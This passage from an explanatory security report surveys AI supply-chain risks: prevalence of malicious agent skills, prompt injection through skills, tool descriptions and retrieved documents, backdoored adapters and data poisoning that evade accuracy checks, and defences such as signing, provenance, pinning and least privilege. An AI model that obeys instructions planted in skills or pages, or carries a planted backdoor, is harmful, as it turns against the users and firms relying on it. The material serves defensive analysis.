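Estimates of the share of agent skills that are malicious range from less than 0.1% to 17%, and they vary for much the same reasons as the results of model hub scans. The highest estimate comes from the security company Bitdefender, which analysed skills for the OpenClaw agent in the first weeks after its release. Unit 42 reports that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed carried malicious payloads.

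Two studies using automated analysis each flagged about 5% of agent skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found high-severity problems in 5.2% of 31,132 skills. It had to exclude 7,353 whose repositories no longer existed, and these may have included a larger share of malicious ones. Pandey and colleagues used a language model to read each skill and give it a threat score, and about one in twenty scored high enough to count as suspicious or malicious. Human reviewers had not finished checking these scores. They found no threats in 140 skills that the model had rated harmless, so it probably misses few attacks, but this doesn't show how many of the skills it flagged are harmless.

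Researchers find far fewer malicious skills when they require stronger proof. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills, ran the suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake credentials, and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 were malicious, or one in 627 of the total. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and had people review a sample of those it flagged. It found 82 that hide an attack behind a useful function, not counting security testing tools or skills that openly declare a harmful purpose. Both counts are minimums, since neither study had people examine every skill. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that there is no reliable reference set of malicious skills, so a scanner's results are better read as alerts.

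The number of malicious skills also doesn't measure the number of attackers. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a single actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) manually confirmed 76 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace, but counted copies under different names as separate skills.

These scans also go out of date quickly. The June study that found 82 hidden attacks flagged none of the 2,512 skills it collected from skills.sh. That result may have been correct at the time, but a few weeks later the cloned Paperclip skills were on that marketplace's list of trending skills.

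### Whether prompt injection belongs in a supply-chain threat model

The argument for including this text is that it comes from third parties and affects what the system does. An attacker can publish one web page that thousands of agents will read, much as one poisoned package reaches thousands of machines. The team also has to ask similar questions about both, including who wrote it, who can change it, and what it could make the system do.

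On the other hand, the contractor's manual reached the firm exactly as the contractor wrote it, so checking a signature or a hash would have revealed nothing wrong. The label would also lose much of its meaning if it covered every e-mail an assistant reads. OWASP's 2026 list has separate entries for the two, with prompt injection first and the supply chain fourth (SC Media, *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*).

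The absence of tampering is not a strong reason to exclude an attack from a supply-chain threat model. Most malware on PyPI arrives in newly created packages, which reach their victims exactly as the attacker wrote them, and hardly anyone would leave those out. A package differs from an e-mail in that somebody chose the package and made it a lasting part of the system.

By this test, an installed skill belongs in the supply chain. It has a publisher and a version, and a team can refuse to install it, pin its version or review each update. Its instructions are also an injection risk, but the team's best chance to stop them is before installation. A tool description belongs in the supply chain too, although the supplier can change it without releasing a new version. A web page that an agent happens to open is an input, and the team should assume it may be hostile.

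A firm can treat some retrieved documents as components, but not all. If it selects a supplier's manual and keeps it in the index, it can name the manual's source and review the manual when it changes. If the index takes in every incoming e-mail, nobody has selected the e-mails, and the firm can only limit what the model may do after reading one. In both cases the threat model needs a row for the document, which should include its author and the people who can edit it.

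## How protections are used and how they have held up

Many controls in the engineering firm's threat model consist of checking a component before using it. Four kinds of evidence can support such a check, and each establishes something different. The last column gives the trust boundary numbers from the firm's threat model.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Where it helps |
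|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one that someone hashed earlier | Whether the earlier file was safe | Package install (1), model download (2), container build (6), model loading (8) |
| Signature | Whoever controls a certain key or account released the file | Whether that was the real owner, and what they intended | Model download (2), release (7), model loading (8), automatic updates (13) |
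| Provenance | Which process built the file, and from what | Whether the source and the process were safe | Package install (1), container build (6), release (7) |
| Bill of materials | Which components a product contains | Whether any of them is malicious | Package install (1), container build (6) |

A hash is useful only if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't change. If a download page provides both a file and its hash, an intruder who can replace one can usually replace the other. A team should therefore record the hash in its own repository when it reviews the file.

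The provenance schemes in-toto and SLSA often appear together. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that in-toto produces signed records for each step of a build, and SLSA adds levels of assurance on top. SLSA 1.0 has three build levels. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from the signing key. The levels rate how hard the provenance is to forge, not the source code, so a malicious program can reach level 3.

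A bill of materials mostly saves time after an attack. On 21 October, a company with an up-to-date list could have searched it for LiteLLM 1.107.0 instead of asking every team. But a tool that compiles the list from package managers will miss code that developers copied by hand, such as the vLLM file that Lumelsky found in SGLang.

### A valid signature on a malicious release

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process as planned. Besides the isolated environments and short-lived credentials, Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists signatures on all container images, version labels that nobody can move after a release, and separate repositories for validation and release.

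In October the attacker pointed this improved pipeline at a lookalike repository and then used it. A user who checked the signature would have correctly found that LiteLLM's pipeline had signed the release, but the signing software could not check whether the code was what LiteLLM's engineers wanted to publish.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days after the October attack, and in November it switched to keyless signing, which doesn't use a stored key. The pipeline now proves its identity for each release and receives a certificate that soon expires. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but it wouldn't have prevented the October attack, because LiteLLM's own pipeline would still have received a valid certificate.

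A provenance record might have helped, depending on how much it covered. A record of every repository that supplied code would have included "Berri-AI", and a user who compared that name with the expected "BerriAI" could have noticed the hyphen. A record that named only the repository holding the release instructions would have looked normal.

Red Hat had already suffered a similar attack. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how, on 1 June 2026, more than 30 Red Hat packages appeared on npm containing a program that steals credentials and spreads itself. The attacker had used a maintainer's compromised account to put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches (temporary copies of the code). The workflow obtained publishing credentials from npm in the normal way, and the packages carried valid SLSA provenance. The protection on the main branch did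 not apply because the attacker didn't touch that branch.

In the March attack on LiteLLM, by contrast, the attackers uploaded their packages without going through the pipeline. Provenance protects much better against someone who has stolen only a publishing password than against someone who controls the build. Users can better protect themselves against the latter by checking the contents of the provenance record as well as its signature. A rule that accepted only builds from the main branch would probably have rejected the malicious Red Hat packages.

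### Rebuilding ordinary software

Comparing a release with its source doesn't require trusting the pipeline. This comparison revealed the tampering in LiteLLM's October package, but Singh also shows that real releases can be untidy. The label for version 1.107.0 pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0, and the released source most closely matched a later state of the repository.

A project has to make its ordinary releases reproducible before a mismatch between a published release and an independent rebuild is useful evidence of tampering. Once it has, a rebuild can reveal tampering by a compromised build machine even if the release has a valid signature.

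### Why the same check fails for weights

Training gives different weights each time partly because graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

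A mismatch between two training runs therefore proves nothing, a problem that Cesarano and Monperrus call the verifiability gap. They define an artefact as verifiable if anyone who accepts it can independently confirm that it is what its producer claims. In their view, SLSA and in-toto only move the problem, because the user has to trust whoever signed the record of the training run. They discuss three possible answers.

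They consider it most practical to check the deterministic steps separately. Preparing data, changing file formats and quantising can all give identical results when repeated with the same software, so ordinary hashes can verify these steps. Only the training step then needs a signed account of what happened. The engineering firm could quantise its merged weights again on another machine, using a separately obtained copy of the tool, and compare the hashes. This would reveal a tampered conversion tool at boundary 5, but not weights designed to misbehave after an honest conversion, like those Egashira and colleagues made, because both machines would produce the same harmful file.

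An auditor can also make a statistical comparison by repeating the training several times, measuring how much the results vary, and checking whether the published model falls within that range. The choice of measurement matters a great deal because Lelle's clean and backdoored adapters got the same score on ordinary prompts, so an auditor who compared accuracy would have passed the backdoored one. Most users of large base models also can't afford to repeat the training.

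Hardware attestation can verify how a model was trained without repeating the training. A processor with a protected area runs the training program and uses a key from the chip's manufacturer to sign a statement of which software it loaded. This makes it much harder for the operator of a training cluster to lie about the procedure, though users have to trust the manufacturer. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this method and statistical comparison promising, but note that neither exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs.

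All three methods concern the training procedure, which can be followed correctly with poisoned data. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and even a perfectly attested training run would not have kept those documents out.

### Progress towards repeatable training

Much of the variation in training comes from choices that make it faster, so it can be reduced. PyTorch has settings that make many operations repeatable, but they usually slow training down, and its documentation doesn't promise identical results on different hardware or with different versions of the library.

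In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got exactly matching weights when training small models on three types of Nvidia processor. They calculated at higher precision than they needed and recorded how the first machine rounded borderline results, so that a second machine could round the same way. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) presents a software library with the same aim, which fixes the order of operations and the rounding.

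The larger of the two models in the 2024 experiment was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, less than 2% as many as a 7-billion-weight model. An outsider also needs the training data to repeat the training, and few developers publish it. Repeatable training is more useful inside one organisation. The engineering firm has its own documents and trains only an adapter, so it could run the job on two separate accounts and compare the results. That would protect boundary 4 against an intruder with access to only one account.

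### Tracing a model's ancestors

The second gap is in traceability, which Cesarano and Monperrus define as the ability to list and verify everything an artefact came from and everything derived from it. Traceability matters most when a widely used component turns out to be bad.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion pairs of images and captions that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended that developers withdraw, where feasible, models trained on the dataset. Nobody could compile a list of those models automatically, because no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it.

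Model cards, dataset cards and AI bills of materials describe artefacts one at a time, so they don't connect a merged model to its parent models. Cesarano and Monperrus also propose recording release decisions, such as the safety score a model had to reach, because changing that threshold can change which model is released even if the training stays the same.

They argue that in-toto and SLSA can't represent all this because both were designed for repeatable steps with a single parent. The single-parent claim is debatable, since both formats can list several inputs. The stronger objection is that neither was built to describe a nondeterministic training run or a release decision.

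Commercial obstacles may be harder to remove. A developer may have licensed its data under terms that forbid disclosure, regard its training method as a trade secret, or fear lawsuits over what the records contain. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore propose signed statements that reveal only selected facts, and expect that contracts or regulators will have to require some of these statements.

### Pinning the whole assembly

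Pinning protects the boundaries where outside files enter, mainly 1, 2, 5, 6 and 13. Pinning to a hash is safer than pinning to a version label, because attackers can point a label at a changed file, as they did with Trivy's add-on for GitHub, but the changed file won't match the original hash. In March, LiteLLM's pipeline did not pin the Trivy scanner or, as JFrog points out, check its hash.

Ordinary lists of pinned versions also leave out the connections specific to AI systems. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a file that pins the complete assembly, including which adapter belongs to which base model and which search index belongs to the model that produced its numbers. Software could then block a mismatched pair from starting. Commercial models are the hardest to pin, because the provider keeps the weights and can replace or withdraw them. The firm can store a local copy of its packages,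 but not of a model it reaches through boundary 12.

### Waiting or patching

Many security teams wait several days before adopting new versions so that others have time to discover malicious ones. The recent cases give evidence for and against a seven-day delay.

| Case | What happened | Effect of a seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Malicious versions available for about 40 minutes (maintainers) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) | Avoids the attack |
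| LiteLLM, October | Malicious version on PyPI for about 1 hour 45 minutes | Avoids the attack |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | Malicious for about three weeks | Doesn't help |
| SQL injection in LiteLLM | First attack about 36 hours after the widely distributed warning | Leaves the flaw open to attack |
| Code execution in Langflow | First attack 20 hours after the advisory | Leaves the flaw open to attack |

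How long a firm is exposed depends on when it starts counting. LiteLLM included its fix for the SQL injection in a stable release before it published the advisory, and the first attack came more than five days after the advisory. A firm that counted seven days from the release would have installed the fix less than two days after the first attack, while one that counted from the arrival of the automatic warning would have been exposed for about five and a half days.

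Delaying an update by a week makes sense when the new version is more dangerous than the old one during that week. If the update contains no security fix, waiting does almost no harm. Waiting is riskier when the update fixes a known flaw that attackers can reach. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and the flaw has a 1% chance of being exploited during the week. If both would do the same damage, waiting is about a hundred times more dangerous than patching. Both figures are made up, but the malicious share would have to be very high to reverse the result.

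The firm could reconcile the two with the following rules:

1. Delay ordinary updates for seven days from their release. Include transitive dependencies and tools in the release pipeline, since the March attack arrived through a scanner.
2. Skip the delay if attackers can reach the flaw in the firm's own system, or if there is evidence that they are already using it. A high severity score alone isn't enough.
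3. Confirm the emergency through someone other than the publisher. An attacker with the kind of access that October's had could also publish a false security advisory.
4. Install the smallest update that contains the fix, pin it by hash, and try it first on a machine without credentials.
5. Until the fix is in place, block access to the vulnerable part or switch it off.

The gateway's login code would qualify for the exception, because every computer in the office can reach it. A flaw in the conversion tool could normally wait. The fourth rule depends partly on maintainers, who sometimes adapt a fix to older versions so that users can install it without new features. LiteLLM did this for part of its fix for the Host header bypass.

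LiteLLM's private registry lets some organisations patch a flaw before attackers learn of it. *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) justifies this early access by how quickly attackers can now use AI agents to turn a public patch into an exploit. Everyone else stays vulnerable in the meantime, and the registry becomes another channel that attackers would like to control.

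Delays also depend on some users not waiting. A user who installed the March release discovered the attack when his computer crashed. If every user waited a week, such accidental discoveries would also come a week later. This objection is weaker for attacks that specialists can find by inspecting new packages, and a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the October release within half an hour. Registries can also do some of this inspection before anyone installs a package. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that npm maintainers who put a package in a staging area can approve it only after a malware scan finishes.

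### Short-lived publishing credentials

A stolen publishing password works until someone cancels it. Trusted publishing, which both PyPI and npm offer, replaces the password by setting up the registry to accept releases from a specified pipeline. It protects boundary 7 for a firm that publishes packages and, indirectly, boundary 1 for everyone who installs them.

The maintainer first tells the registry which pipeline may publish. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) lists the owner, repository and workflow filename among the settings for npm. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. The registry checks the statement against the settings and, as Datadog Security Labs explain, exchanges it for a short-lived publishing credential with narrow permissions. A scanner that steals the credential has little time to use it.

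The comparison has to identify the right repository, and names are unreliable because people can rename or delete repositories. In April, GitHub (2026) recognised this problem for workflows that log in to cloud services, where anyone who took over a name that an owner or repository had given up could obtain statements that matched the old settings. GitHub added permanent ID numbers to the statements, automatically for repositories created after 18 June.

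npm had a similar flaw until the autumn. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages whose publishing rights depended on a repository's name and not on its permanent ID. An attacker who exploited this would not have needed to steal a credential. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report.

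The 1,500 packages were vulnerable, but that doesn't mean anyone attacked them. Together they had been downloaded more than 10 million times, a modest total compared with LiteLLM's weekly installs. Bloom, which sells protection against such risks, also reports blocking a customer's AI agent that tried to install one of the packages. This isn't evidence of an attack either, because the article doesn't show that the package contained anything malicious.

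Even a flawless version of trusted publishing would have accepted the October release of LiteLLM and Red Hat's malicious packages, because the requests came from the approved pipelines. It solves the problem of leaked passwords but doesn't control who can change or start the pipeline. Some projects have also had to keep a password for releases that trusted publishing didn't cover. GitHub removed one reason for this in September by allowing several pipelines for each npm package.

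### Isolation and least privilege

Isolation limits what a compromised component can reach. It protects boundaries 1, 4, 5 and 8, where the firm runs other people's code or loads their files. It also protects boundary 7, where a single pipeline can otherwise expose everything. The separate environments that Dholakia and Jaff planned after March would keep a poisoned scanner away from the publishing credentials.

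Trivy's own weakness was a privileged job that ran code from pull requests. GitHub has announced that from 2 December 2026 it will by default block the event that starts such jobs in public repositories. This is likely to help many projects whose maintainers don't know about the problem, though some maintainers will switch the event back on to keep an old workflow running.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions it needs. Least privilege was the more important omission at LiteLLM in October, when the agents' token carried the owner's permissions. If the token could only have proposed changes, the thief could not have used it to run jobs on internal repositories or switch off the rules that protected them.

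Those rules did force the attacker to switch them off, which Wang calls the noisier approach. An alarm on any change to the rules could have given the maintainers 30 to 90 minutes' warning before the malicious release. It was the middle of the night in California, so the alarm would have needed to wake someone or stop the pipeline automatically.

Because one token had excessive permissions, LiteLLM had to assume during the recovery that the attacker had copied every credential in the organisation. It removed all members from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and began replacing the tokens for every internal system and supplier.

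The same principle protects the running service at boundary 11, where the ticketing tool should have only the rights of the person asking, and at boundary 12, where the gateway holds provider keys. LiteLLM was among the programs affected by the MCP flaw, in which the start command ran whatever it received. Before the fix, anyone with a valid gateway key could reach the vulnerable function. According to LiteLLM, the repaired version also requires an administrator's role, so a key stolen from an ordinary employee is no longer enough.

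### How widely organisations use these protections

There is much more advice on protections than evidence on whether organisations use them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal, a British innovation company, and the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports their survey of 18 people from 13 organisations, conducted before a workshop. The participants came from government, start-ups and established companies, in fields including finance, transport and defence.

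Of these participants, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed suppliers because of problems with trust or compliance. These percentages match 14 and 5 of the 18 participants, so they are probably shares of individuals, some of whom had the same employer. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share with limited or partial visibility could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 91%. People who attend a workshop on supply-chain security also know and care more about the subject than most, so visibility elsewhere may well be worse.

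The survey did not measure how many organisations check signatures or keep bills of materials. For models, Cesarano and Monperrus cite 2023 research that found provenance on Hugging Face was often incomplete and rarely signed. The Open Source Security Foundation released a model-signing tool in 2025, so the share of signed models may have grown since. Cesarano and Monperrus still describe AI bills of materials as a proposal. Pinning is probably more common but far from universal, judging by the model repositories that Liu and colleagues studied.

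Registries can raise the uptake of protections by changing their defaults, within limits. InfoQ (2026) notes that npm users automatically get only the moderate protections, while trusted publishing and the staging area are optional and unevenly adopted. For a decade npm has declined to make authors sign their packages, because this would discourage contributors. That concern is reasonable for a registry that depends on volunteers, but as a result users can't assume that a package's author has taken the strongest precautions.

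### What the law requires of suppliers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to take due care in using third-party components, including open-source ones, and keep a bill of materials in a machine-readable format.

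That list has to cover only the top-level dependencies, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. A product could therefore comply without listing LiteLLM if LiteLLM were only a dependency of its agent framework. The Act is more helpful on the conflict between waiting and patching, because manufacturers must release security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. This makes it easier to install the fixes quickly and delay the features. Volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose don't have a manufacturer's duties.

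The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must give companies that build on their models documentation about what the models can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, but not from the summary, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also protect them with adequate cybersecurity. For high-risk systems, the Act requires measures against poisoned data and poisoned pretrained components where appropriate, but those rules do not apply yet. The Act does not specifically require providers to sign their weights or prove how they trained them.
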